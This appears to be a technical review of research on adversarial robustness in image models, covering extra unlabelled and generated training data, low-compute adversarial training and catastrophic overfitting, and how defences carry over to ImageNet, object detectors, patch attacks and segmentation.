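Labels are often the expensive part of a dataset, but robustness needs few extra ones. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proves that in Schmidt's two-class problem the additional examples can all be unlabelled, so the learner needs only as many labels as it would for ordinary accuracy. The intuition is that robustness requires the answer to stay the same near each input, and one can train a model for that without knowing whether the answer is right.

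Carmon and colleagues first train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images and use it to guess labels for the rest, then run adversarial training on everything. Adding 500,000 unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy to 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES, and raised clean accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7%. On SVHN, adding 531,000 extra images with their labels removed produced gains of 4 to 10 points. Using the true labels added at most one more point.

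The extra images alone did not produce robustness. An ordinary network trained on the same enlarged CIFAR-10 set reached 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy.

The added images must also be relevant. In the two-class problem, if only a fraction α of them belong to either class, the learner needs 1/α times as many relevant images as it would if all of them did. If half are irrelevant, it needs twice as many relevant images, and so four times as many in total. This matters when collecting images from the web, as Carmon and colleagues did. Their source, 80 Million Tiny Images, was later withdrawn because it contained offensive pictures, and researchers turned to generated images.

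### Generated images

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, trained an image generator on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They labelled its output with an ordinary classifier, then adversarially trained a model on the real and generated images together. With 100 million generated images, this raised the best robust accuracy achieved without outside data from 57.14% to 66.10%.

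The generator was trained only on images that were also available to the classifier, so the gain on CIFAR-10 must mean that earlier training had left much of the information in the 50,000 images unused. Schmidt's lower bound still applies, because training a generator and then a classifier is another way of learning from the same n examples. On the two-class problem, this method could not succeed with fewer examples than the bound requires.

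Gowal and colleagues think extra images help when they add variety. When they blended pairs of training images, 90% of the blends were closest to another training image, so they added little. Images from their best generator were closest to an unseen test image as often as to a training image. Even blurry images sampled from a Gaussian fitted to each class raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. Image quality also matters, and Bartoldson and colleagues included it in their scaling law, using FID as the measure. But FID does not capture everything that makes a generated image useful. One generator in Gowal's comparison had a better (lower) FID than the best generator, 2.57 against 3.15, but gave 2.6 points less robust accuracy.

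*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer generator and measured how the benefit changes with the number of generated images. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a WideResNet-28-10 trained for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10.

| Generated images | With early stopping | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 54.37% | 45.29% |
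| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 10 million | 64.19% | 64.28% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting disappears by 500,000 images, which supports the view that it comes from having too little data. Using a hundred times as many images adds less than two points.

But the plateau is partly a result of the set-up. Each 400-epoch run processed 20 million images, about 14 million of them generated, so no run could have used all 50 million. When Wang and colleagues trained six times as long on a fixed set of 20 million images, robust accuracy rose from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without generated images, doubling training from 400 to 800 epochs had made the best result slightly worse. Extra images therefore help mostly by making longer training and larger networks worthwhile.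 Without either, most of the benefit comes from the first million extra images.

Generated images help less on some datasets than others. On CIFAR-100, with the larger WideResNet, Wang and colleagues reached 42.67% robust accuracy, compared with 30.03% for an earlier network of the same design trained without generated images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a generator trained only on that dataset raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. A generator trained on ImageNet, from which Tiny-ImageNet comes, raised it to 31.30%. Most of that improvement comes from the extra photographs the generator was trained on. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet both have 500 training images per class, so that number can't explain why the first generator helped so little. Perhaps larger pictures are harder to imitate from so few examples. On ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues gained only 0.86 points from generated images.

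### Very large datasets without adversarial training

The effect of data is much weaker in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, which covers 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. On average, ten times the data lowered the rate at which altered images fooled a model by 3.2 percentage points, compared with the 13.4 points for model size mentioned earlier.

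Even the 3.2 is probably too high an estimate of data's effect. Larger models usually have larger training sets, so a comparison by data alone attributes some of the effect of model size to data. When the study fitted both at once, ten times the data was associated with a drop of 0.46 points in the attack's success rate, and ten times the parameters with a drop of 12.53. By that estimate, going from the smallest training set to the largest would lower the success rate by only about two points.

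Careful selection of training images may matter more than their number. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million selected images and was fooled 10.3% of the time. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images did almost as well. The models also differ in architecture and training method, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of selection.

None of this contradicts the large gains on CIFAR-10, because this study used corruptions, masks and other black-box changes instead of worst-case attacks.

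### Small and uneven datasets

Real datasets are often long-tailed, with many examples of a few classes and very few of the rest. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) tested the effect of this imbalance on a toy problem with two classes and two numbers per input. As one class went from equally common to five times as common as the other, accuracy on the rarer class fell, and that class's robust error was higher with adversarial training than with ordinary training. The result for robust error may not carry over to deep networks, where ordinary training usually leaves no robustness at all. The drop in accuracy is a more general concern, since a classifier can keep its average accuracy high by moving its decision boundary into the region where the rare class's examples lie.

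Overall robust accuracy, the usual measure, can hide poor robustness on rare classes. Suppose a test set has 950 images of a common class and 50 of a rare one, and a model's robust accuracy is 60% on the common class and 10% on the rare one. Its overall robust accuracy is 57.5%, but its balanced accuracy, the average over classes, is only 35%. *TAET* (2025) found that most work on long-tailed robustness still reported the overall figure, and argues for reporting the balanced one. It also found that robustness on long-tailed data improves more slowly than clean accuracy and is prone to overfitting.

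*Taming the Long Tail* (2026) corrects class imbalance by adjusting the size of the training attack for each class and as training proceeds. Its method, RobustLT, can be added to existing forms of adversarial training, and it improved robustness most for the rare classes.

Few-shot learning, where a model gets only a handful of examples per class, is close to the setting of Schmidt's theorem. Those examples can be enough for clean accuracy but too few for robustness. A model already trained on a large related dataset has an advantage, because the theorem assumes a learner that starts with no knowledge of where the classes lie.

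Medical images often combine these difficulties, with few scans overall and very few of rare diseases. None of the experiments above used medical images, so any advice is an extrapolation. The Tiny-ImageNet results suggest that a generator trained only on a hospital's own small collection would help little, and that one trained on a large set of similar scans could help much more. Unlabelled scans may be the better option where they exist. The classifier that labels them does not have to be highly accurate. When Gowal and colleagues replaced a labeller that was 95.7% accurate with one that was 74.5% accurate, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 2.6 points. Labelling errors concentrated in a rare disease could do more damage than this average drop suggests.

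## Can robust training be done on a small budget?

Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes roughly eight to eleven times as much compute as ordinary training. The best low-compute alternatives come within a percentage point of its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and take about 40% as long, but some of them fail badly on other datasets.

### The cost of each attack step

Training a network alternates between a forward pass, which computes the output and the loss, and a backward pass, which works back through the layers to find the gradients. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an ordinary backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, so a weight update takes the equivalent of three. An attack step needs only the gradient with respect to the image, which halves the compute for the backward pass and brings the step to two. K attack steps and one update therefore take the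 equivalent of 2K + 3 forward passes.

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler rule that counts each attack step as a full update, so adversarial training with K attack steps takes K + 1 times as much compute as ordinary training.

| Attack steps (K) | Forward passes (2K + 3) | Cost relative to ordinary training | Cost by the K + 1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
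| 1 | 5 | 1.7× | 2× |
| 3 | 9 | 3× | 4× |
| 10 | 23 | 7.7× | 11× |

Shafahi and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 in 780 minutes without attacks and cite 5,418 minutes with seven-step attacks. That is 6.9 times as long, which falls between the 5.7 and 8 times given by the two rules.

The choice of loss also affects how much compute training takes. TRADES runs both the clean and the attacked image through the network, which raises the ten-step total from 23 forward passes to 27. This accounts for the ninefold compute figure mentioned earlier.

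Adversarial training on ImageNet took more compute than most groups had. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) used 53 workers in parallel, and Shafahi and colleagues cite another project that used 128 GPUs.

### Reusing gradients

Shafahi and colleagues noticed that one backward pass can produce both gradients, for the weights and for the image. Their "free" method works on a batch, the group of images behind one weight update, as follows:

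1. Add the current perturbation to the images and run one forward and one backward pass.
2. Update the weights with one gradient. With the other, move the perturbation by a full step of ε and clip it to the budget.
3. Repeat this m times on the same batch, then go to the next batch and keep the perturbation as a starting point.

Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of updates the same. With m = 8, a 200-epoch schedule becomes 25 passes through the data.

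With eight repeats (m = 8), training took 785 minutes, almost the same as ordinary training. The network had 46.3% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with ten restarts, compared with 45.5% for seven-step adversarial training, which took seven times as long. Its clean accuracy was about a percentage point lower than with seven-step training. With only two repeats, robust accuracy was 33.4%. On ImageNet, the method took two days on four GPUs and reached 40% accuracy against PGD.

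### One step from a random start

The attack that needs the least compute is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε from the original image. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that FGSM works for training if the attack starts from a random point within ε of the image. Researchers had previously dismissed it because networks trained with it failed against PGD.

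With a budget of 8, the red value of 120 from earlier can move anywhere between 112 and 128. If the gradient is positive and the random start is 113, a step of 10 ends at 123. If the start is 125, the step would end at 135, so the method clips it to 128. The attacked values therefore end up at different distances from the original.

Wong and colleagues trained the networks below on CIFAR-10 with the same fast schedule, which uses fewer epochs and lower-precision arithmetic. They tested each network against perturbations of up to 8/255, using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

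| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| one step of 8/255, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| one step of 8/255, random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| one step of 10/255, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| one step of 16/255, random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| "free", m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

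"Fast is better than free" describes single-step training as equal to PGD training, but that is true only of older PGD results. Under the same schedule, seven-step PGD scored 4.6 points higher and took 5.7 times as long. The schedule may have saved more time than the single-step attack did. An earlier seven-step run, on a different network, took 4,966 minutes, about 70 times as long as the paper's own seven-step run.

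### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table are cases of what Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting. Unlike robust overfitting, it is sudden. Accuracy against PGD falls to almost zero within about an epoch, while the network still resists the single-step attack used in training.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, describes a collapse in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. A rerun with more frequent checkpoints showed that the drop took about 75 batches, or a fifth of an epoch. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% around the same time, so the collapse was not visible in the training log.

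A single-step attack works only if the loss changes almost linearly along the step. Training against such an attack can therefore reduce the loss either by making the network robust or by curving the loss surface so that the step ends at a harmless point. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) showed formally that a network with this kind of curved loss surface can be a global minimum of single-step training.

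*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) found this bending in a collapsed network trained at 8/255. Single-step attacks of 2/255 often fooled it, but larger ones of 6/255 mostly failed. The network had fitted the distances it saw in training and was weak at distances in between. This would explain Wong's two failures, because a full step from the original image and a double-size step from a random start both always put the attacked pixel values at the edge of the budget.

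Pan looked at why further training doesn't undo the damage. Moving in a straight line from a healthy running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about three quarters of the robust accuracy. Minimizing the loss therefore barely pushes the weights back. Pan tested this on one small architecture and one dataset, and the mathematical argument is informal.

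Other papers explain the collapse differently. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports that a collapsed network has lost nearly all the features it had learned to share between classes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the failure to a backdoor, where a network learns to react to a hidden trigger pattern. These explanations may all be compatible, but the bent loss surface is the most useful in practice because measuring it takes little compute.

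Teymourian and colleagues check for collapse by comparing the gradient at the attack's starting point with the gradient at the attacked image. Training already does almost all the computation needed for both. In one run, the two gradients began to point in different directions about 50 batches before the collapse was visible in accuracy. A weak attack is a poor substitute for this check, because accuracy under three small PGD steps rose to 86% during Pan's collapse.

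### Fixes and what they cost

The simplest fix is to stop before the collapse, but the network then misses much of its training. Wong's network, trained without a random start, reached only 38.9% robust accuracy this way, with 71.1% clean accuracy.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty robust training methods. N-FGSM uses more noise before the attack step, which adds almost no computation. GradAlign penalises differences between gradients at nearby points, which discourages curvature in the loss, but training takes nearly three times as long as with N-FGSM. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from information saved earlier in training. On Tiny-ImageNet it needed 18.6 GB of memory, about four times as much as simple single-step training.

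SORA changes the size of the step according to how bent the loss is:

step = min(16/255, 0.02 / (1 − v))

Here v is 1 when the loss is linear along the step and falls as the loss curves. At v = 0.9 the formula gives 0.2, so the cap of 16/255 applies. At v = 0.5 it gives 0.04, or about 10/255. SORA then draws a random step between zero and the resulting limit for each pixel value. It takes v from earlier batches, so it needs no extra passes.

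The benefit is clearest outside the usual benchmarks. On PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, SORA kept 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while N-FGSM and another method that does well on CIFAR-10 both kept less than 2%. The gap was much smaller on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with 18.6% for SORA and 15.5% for N-FGSM. Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings for the older methods, but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and datasets such as CIFAR-10. A hospital that copied a training method and settings from CIFAR-10 could end up with almost no robustness, and a long search for better settings could use up the compute it had saved.

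Pan's fix is to replace the weights with their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this reset, while the runs that used it had no collapses and averaged 50.45% robust accuracy. But the timing has to be right. With a ten-point threshold, one run reset an epoch later and finished at 7.9% instead of 50.6%.

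Four successful runs are weak evidence of reliability, since Pan calculates that they are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also does not work for plain FGSM training, because in that case the running average drifts too.

### Training on smaller images first

Single-step methods reduce the compute spent on attacks. AdvXL, the method Wang and colleagues present in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, also reduces the compute spent on processing images. It has a long, lightweight first stage and a short, more intensive second one. By default, the first stage shrinks ImageNet images from 224 × 224 to 112 × 112 pixels and attacks them with one step. The second uses full-size images and three steps.

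A vision transformer cuts each picture into patches, so halving the width and height in the first stage leaves a quarter as many patches to process. The first stage also uses one attack step instead of three, which halves the compute by the K + 1 rule. Each first-stage picture therefore takes about an eighth as much compute as a second-stage one.

Wang and colleagues used a medium-sized transformer on ImageNet to compare ways of reducing the images in the first stage. All the runs below include the full-size second stage.

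| Pictures in the first stage | First-stage compute | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| full size | 1× | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| shrunk to 112 × 112 | 0.25× | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| one large block kept, 75% removed | 0.25× | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| random patches kept, 75% removed | 0.25× | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Shrinking the images loses the least, probably because the whole object stays visible. The second stage is essential, since robust accuracy without it was only 39.3%. It adds about 60% to the compute used by the shrunken first stage, so the whole run saves closer to two thirds of the compute than three quarters. Using three attack steps in the first stage instead of one doubled the compute, but robust accuracy stayed at 52.5%.

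The AdvXL run that reached 52.5% robust accuracy is more relevant to a small budget than the record-breaking runs. It used about a fifth of the compute of an earlier transformer of the same size, which had 76.6% clean accuracy and 53.5% under AutoAttack. AdvXL's figure comes from an attack weaker than AutoAttack, so the true gap in robustness is probably more than one point.

At the other end, the record-setting model described earlier has a billion parameters and was trained on 5.12 billion web pictures shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels. It reached 71.0% under AutoAttack, with about twelve times the compute of the previous best. Wang and colleagues estimate that the same run with full-size pictures and strong attacks throughout would have taken 20 times as much compute. Even so, they estimate that training at this scale takes thousands of GPU-days or their equivalent, so only a well-funded laboratory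 can afford it. More recent work has improved the result only slightly. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reports 71.54% on ImageNet using generated images.

### Starting from a finished network

Another way to save compute is to take a network that someone else has already trained and train it further on attacked images. The ImageNet comparison by Wang and colleagues includes two large convolutional networks of nearly the same size. One started from pretrained weights and had 57.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. The other used adversarial training from the start and had 58.5%, with almost three times the compute. The networks differ slightly in their first layers, and the comparison leaves out the compute used for pretraining, which is reasonable for someone who can download the weights.

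A short adversarial fine-tune can leave other models further behind in robustness. The best of the briefly fine-tuned CLIP models described earlier was 17.5 points behind a larger model trained on attacked images throughout. AdvXL's second stage is also a short fine-tune, but it starts from a network that already has some robustness, which may be why it works so well.

### Smaller networks for devices

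A phone or camera needs a network that takes little compute to run, even if training it took a lot. In robust distillation, a small network learns to match the outputs of a large robust one, including on attacked images. If a pass through the large network takes seven times as much compute as a pass through the small one, running the large network once per image adds the equivalent of 7 small-network forward passes to the 23 already needed to train the small network against a ten-step attack, or about 30%. Training the large network takes additional compute, unless a robust one is already available. Each later prediction takes a seventh as much compute as it would with the large network.

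In the WideResNet pairs compared earlier, a small network that learned to match the larger one perfectly would gain only about three points of accuracy.

Pruning removes weights, which reduces storage but speeds up predictions only if the hardware can skip the missing weights. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 shrinks the weights of a 36-million-parameter network from 144 MB to 36 MB.

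Although these savings are predictable, robust accuracy has to be measured again on the compressed network because it can change unpredictably. This is harder if quantisation rounds the network's activations as well as its weights. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD can stall as it did on the defences broken in 2018, and the same workaround applies.

### The methods on equal terms

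Pan and Yao trained every method for 100 epochs with the same small network on each dataset, without added images, and ran each method three times. The table at the end gives their AutoAttack results at 8/255 and Pan's later result under the same protocol. The times are for CIFAR-10, where the multi-step run took just under two hours.

The multi-step row, like the single-step methods, includes weight averaging. Without it, multi-step training scored only 44.33% on CIFAR-10 and took almost the same time. A fast method that uses averaging can therefore look better than PGD training just because the PGD run lacks averaging.

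On CIFAR-10, the top four methods are within half a point, too close to rank with so few runs. The differences are clearer on the two harder datasets, where NuAT, which penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images, falls far behind. LIET, which removes label information during training, stays close to multi-step training on all three datasets. Pan helped develop both LIET and the benchmark, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

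Because of the ban on added images, these results also don't show whether single-step training would stay stable in the much longer runs that use tens of millions of generated images and pass 70% on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Relative training time | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 1.00× | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| Pan's method with weight resets | about 0.5× | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
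| NuAT | 0.42× | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| LIET | 0.37× | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| FGSM-PGI | 0.38× | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% |
| GradAlign | 0.80× | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| N-FGSM | 0.28× | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| "Free" training | 0.28× | 44.34% | 21.76% | 13.51% |
| Single step, random start | 0.27× | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| Single step, no random start | 0.28× | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |

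## Do defences built on small image benchmarks work on other tasks?

Adversarial training also works for full-size photographs, object detectors and models that combine images with text, but it usually needs a different training recipe and leaves less accuracy under attack than on CIFAR-10. If attacks on a new task succeed within the perturbation budget a defence targets, the defence itself is too weak. A defence can also hold within that budget but fail against other changes, such as a printed pattern worn by the attacker. In that case the threat model was wrong, and a stronger defence for the same budget may not help.

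### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

The usual ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget, which makes robustness on the two datasets look more similar than it is. The billion-parameter model described earlier keeps 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, close to the CIFAR-10 record of about 75% at 8/255. But when Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, attacked one of their own networks at both budgets, its accuracy fell from 56.1% at 4/255 to 30.4% at 8/255. A network of the same design trained for another 25 epochs at 8/255 reached only 33.2%. ImageNet's 1,000 classes probably explain part of the gap between the two datasets, since robust accuracy is also much lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

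The training recipe had to change too. CIFAR-10 recipes usually start from random weights, alter the training pictures mildly and attack each one with ten steps. ImageNet recipes use only one to three steps to save compute, which lowers robust accuracy only slightly. In Singh and colleagues' tests, a second step raised robust accuracy from 46.4% to 47.5%. A third added 0.7 points for a small network and 0.1 for a large one.

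Heavy alterations to training images, such as blending pairs of pictures or blanking out regions, are crucial in ordinary ImageNet training but had made adversarial training collapse. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) therefore kept the alterations mild and raised the perturbation budget gradually. Singh and colleagues found that heavy alterations work if adversarial training starts from a network already trained normally on ImageNet. The same alterations made training fail when ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, started from random weights.

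The table shows results as their changes are added one at a time. It gives robust accuracy at 4/255 for a small ConvNeXt with 29 million parameters and a small vision transformer (ViT) with 22 million.

| Recipe, each row adding to the one above | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| random start, mild alterations, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 31.8% |
| start from an ordinarily trained network | 41.6% | 39.1% |
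| heavy alterations | 46.5% | 39.2% |
| 300 epochs | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| convolutional stem | 49.5% | 48.1% |

The stem is the part of the network that first processes the image. The standard stem cuts the image into separate squares, while the convolutional stem passes small overlapping filters over it. Together the changes added 12 points for the ConvNeXt and 16 for the ViT, with no images from outside ImageNet and almost no extra parameters. The ConvNeXt's lead over the ViT also shrank from 5.3 points to 1.4, so a comparison under the first recipe would have overstated that lead.

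The two designs still perform similarly. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports 56.4% for a ConvNeXt and 55.5% for a ViT, each with just under 90 million parameters. Singh and colleagues had already reached 56.3% and 54.7% at that size, so progress since 2023 has come mostly from larger models and datasets. Transformers may also benefit more from scale. Wang and colleagues, who trained the billion-parameter model, found that a ConvNeXt led a ViT by 1.7 points after training on ImageNet alone, but a larger ViT led a larger ConvNeXt by 3.7 points after training on 400 million web images.

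Generated images now help more on ImageNet than they did in Gowal's experiment, where they added 0.86 points. Huang and colleagues used 4 million images from a newer generator and gained 4.9 points for the ConvNeXt and 3.3 for the ViT. They gained another 2.1 and 0.7 points, respectively, by also training each classifier to match the generator's internal signals.

### Attacks that training left out

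All the networks below were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. Singh and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also tested them against attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 2 and an ℓ1 budget of 75. The ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

| Network | Parameters | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25M | 33.2% | 18.9% | 3.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29M | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
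| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 29M | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 89M | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 87M | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| ViT-g | 1,013M | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

The ℓ2 budget, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet picture, changes each one by only 1.3 levels, well within the 4 levels covered by ℓ∞ training at 4/255. Changes concentrated in a few numbers are the danger, because the ℓ1 budget lets an attacker move 75 numbers all the way from 0 to 255, far more than the training covers.

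Networks with similar ℓ∞ accuracy can differ greatly under other attacks, so choosing between them by ℓ∞ accuracy alone could easily favour the one that is weaker against all the others. Adding a convolutional stem to the small ConvNeXt raised its ℓ∞ accuracy by less than a percentage point but its accuracy under each of the other attacks by about ten points. Singh and colleagues do not know why. Without the stem, heavy data augmentation raised the network's ℓ∞ accuracy by 4.9 points but lowered its ℓ2 accuracy by 4.3.

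Scale seems to help against all three attacks, but training for the norm used in the attack still matters. On CIFAR-10, the best ℓ∞-trained network in Huang and colleagues' comparison is 73.7% accurate under attack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Bunzel reports an average of 76.4% for the 20 networks on RobustBench's ℓ2 list.

Image size can distort these comparisons. Singh and colleagues found that networks trained on 224 × 224 images do slightly better under ℓ∞ attack when the test images are larger, even though the attacker has more pixels to change. For one large ConvNeXt in Wang and colleagues' comparison, enlarging the images to 320 × 320 raised ℓ∞ accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and ℓ2 accuracy by 9.2. But the total ℓ2 budget stayed the same while the number of pixels roughly doubled, so the attacker could change each pixel less on average. When Singh and colleagues raised the ℓ2 budget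 to keep the change per pixel constant, the gains were marginal, so most of the 9.2 points probably came from an easier test.

RobustBench measures robustness to natural corruptions, such as blur, fog and sensor noise, separately from adversarial robustness, using an altered copy of the CIFAR-10 test set. Huang and colleagues note that adversarial training makes networks rely less on fine detail and more on coarse structure. That should help with pixel noise but less with fog, which changes the coarse structure and can change most pixels by far more than 4 or 8 levels. An adversarially trained network may therefore fail in fog even if its training worked as intended, because its perturbation budget did not cover fog.

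### Moving robust features to new datasets

Researchers with a small dataset often start from an ImageNet network and train it further. Salman and colleagues showed in 2020 that starting from a robust ImageNet classifier gives higher accuracy on unaltered images from other classification datasets than starting from an ordinary one. Li, Chen and Hu (2023) point out in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* that this result did not show that starting from a robust network makes models for tasks such as detection harder to attack.

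Later tests suggest that robustness itself carries over when the further training also uses attacks. Singh and colleagues adapted their ConvNeXt-B, which they had trained against attacks of size 8/255, to three datasets. Under attacks of the same size, its accuracy was 54.8% on Flowers-102 (photographs of 102 kinds of flower), 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 34.2% on CIFAR-100.

Starting from a more robust network helped more on Flowers-102 than on CIFAR. Singh and colleagues' small ConvNeXt beat an earlier transformer by 4.6 points on ImageNet and 3.0 on Flowers-102, but the two were level on both CIFAR datasets. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so they may be too different from the images the networks were first trained on.

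The transferred model's 58.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about three points higher than a WideResNet gets from plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 alone, and its clean accuracy of 93.6% is nine points higher. But its robust accuracy is almost 17 points below the 74.97% of Wu and colleagues' larger transformer, which was trained for a very long time on 50 million generated images. Transfer is therefore most useful where nobody has a good image generator or the compute for such a long training run.

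### Object detection

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. An attacker can make the detector miss objects, mislabel them, misplace their boxes or detect objects that aren't there. In principle, adapting adversarial training to detectors only requires replacing the classification loss with the detector's loss, which sums the errors in the labels and boxes. The scores below are AP50, which is average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. A box counts as correctly placed if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

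Some early defences for object detectors seemed much more robust than they were because their tests used attack steps as large as the whole perturbation budget. Li and colleagues re-tested three of them with 20 PGD steps, each a quarter of the budget. One, known as AARD or RobustDet, had a reported AP50 of 41.5 at 8/255 on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 categories. In the re-test it scored 0.7, lower than an undefended detector's 1.3. It relied on a component that identified attacked images, but that component worked only on large perturbations, and attacks with several small steps evaded it.

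This was a failure of the defence, since the budget had not changed. Three years later, *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still says RobustDet scores higher than adversarial training on attacked images, so the original figures are evidently still in use.

The other two defences, both variants of adversarial training, held up better, at around 20, but did not beat plain adversarial training. Li and colleagues got a larger gain by changing the backbone, the part of a detector that extracts features from the image. The backbone usually comes from an ordinary ImageNet classifier, but they used an adversarially trained one. The table shows results for Faster R-CNN, a common detector, at 4/255 on COCO, a set of everyday scenes with 80 object categories.

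| Training | AP50, unaltered images | AP50 under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 62.2 | 0.1 |
| adversarial, ordinary ResNet-50 backbone | 41.2 | 18.6 |
| adversarial, robust ResNet-50 backbone | 49.3 | 25.5 |
| adversarial, robust ConvNeXt-T backbone | 55.4 | 32.4 |

The likely reason is that robustness takes more training examples than ordinary accuracy does, and COCO has only 118,000 training images, less than a tenth of ImageNet's number. The rest of the detector mattered much less, since three quite different designs scored between 25.2 and 27.7 with the same robust ResNet-50.

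Further training can easily erase a backbone's robustness. On PASCAL VOC, a detector whose robust backbone was trained at the same learning rate as its other parts scored 21.2 under attack, barely better than the 20.0 with an ordinary backbone. Cutting the backbone's learning rate to a tenth of that raised the score to 32.2. Li and colleagues kept training time modest by using the "free" method with four repeats. Full PGD training took 20 times as long and gave about the same robustness.

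These scores are probably a little high, because PGD was the only attack used. AutoAttack is slow on detectors, and parts of it apply only to classification. *LipSSD* (2026) adds that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on a particular attack goal, budget and loss, so it may not protect against other attacks.

### Patches and printed clothing

A person hiding from a camera can carry a printed patch or wear clothing with an adversarial pattern, but can't edit every pixel the camera records. The patch or clothing changes only part of the image, and alters those pixels by much more than 4/255. An ℓ∞ budget describes this attack poorly, however well the detector resists ℓ∞ noise.

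*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts adversarial training to object detection. It places a square patch at a random position inside each object's box, because the detector could learn to find the object from a patch in a fixed position. It then divides the patch into smaller squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients, where changes do the most damage. The attack may change pixels inside those squares by a large amount, and it also adds ℓ∞ noise of up to 4/255 across the whole image.

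Training with patches but no noise gave little protection against patterned clothing, which covers most of a person's body. Doubling the size of the training patches greatly reduced robustness, perhaps because a large patch hides too much of the object. A Faster R-CNN trained with both patches and noise kept an average precision of 60.2% against one clothing pattern and 56.4% against another, although its training had included neither pattern. The first figure was 29.7 points higher than the best earlier defence.

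Li, Zhu and colleagues also found that ℓ∞ training gives some protection against patches. Training on a different threat model can therefore help, but a good ℓ∞ score does not replace testing against patches. Proofs cannot replace that testing yet either, because certified methods for detectors work only for very small perturbations.

### Segmentation

A segmentation model labels every pixel, so an attacker can try to cause hundreds of thousands of errors in one picture. Training usually averages the loss over the pixels, and an attacker who tries to raise that average can easily build a weak attack by accident. The loss can keep growing at pixels that already have the wrong label, so the average may rise while other pixels stay correct.

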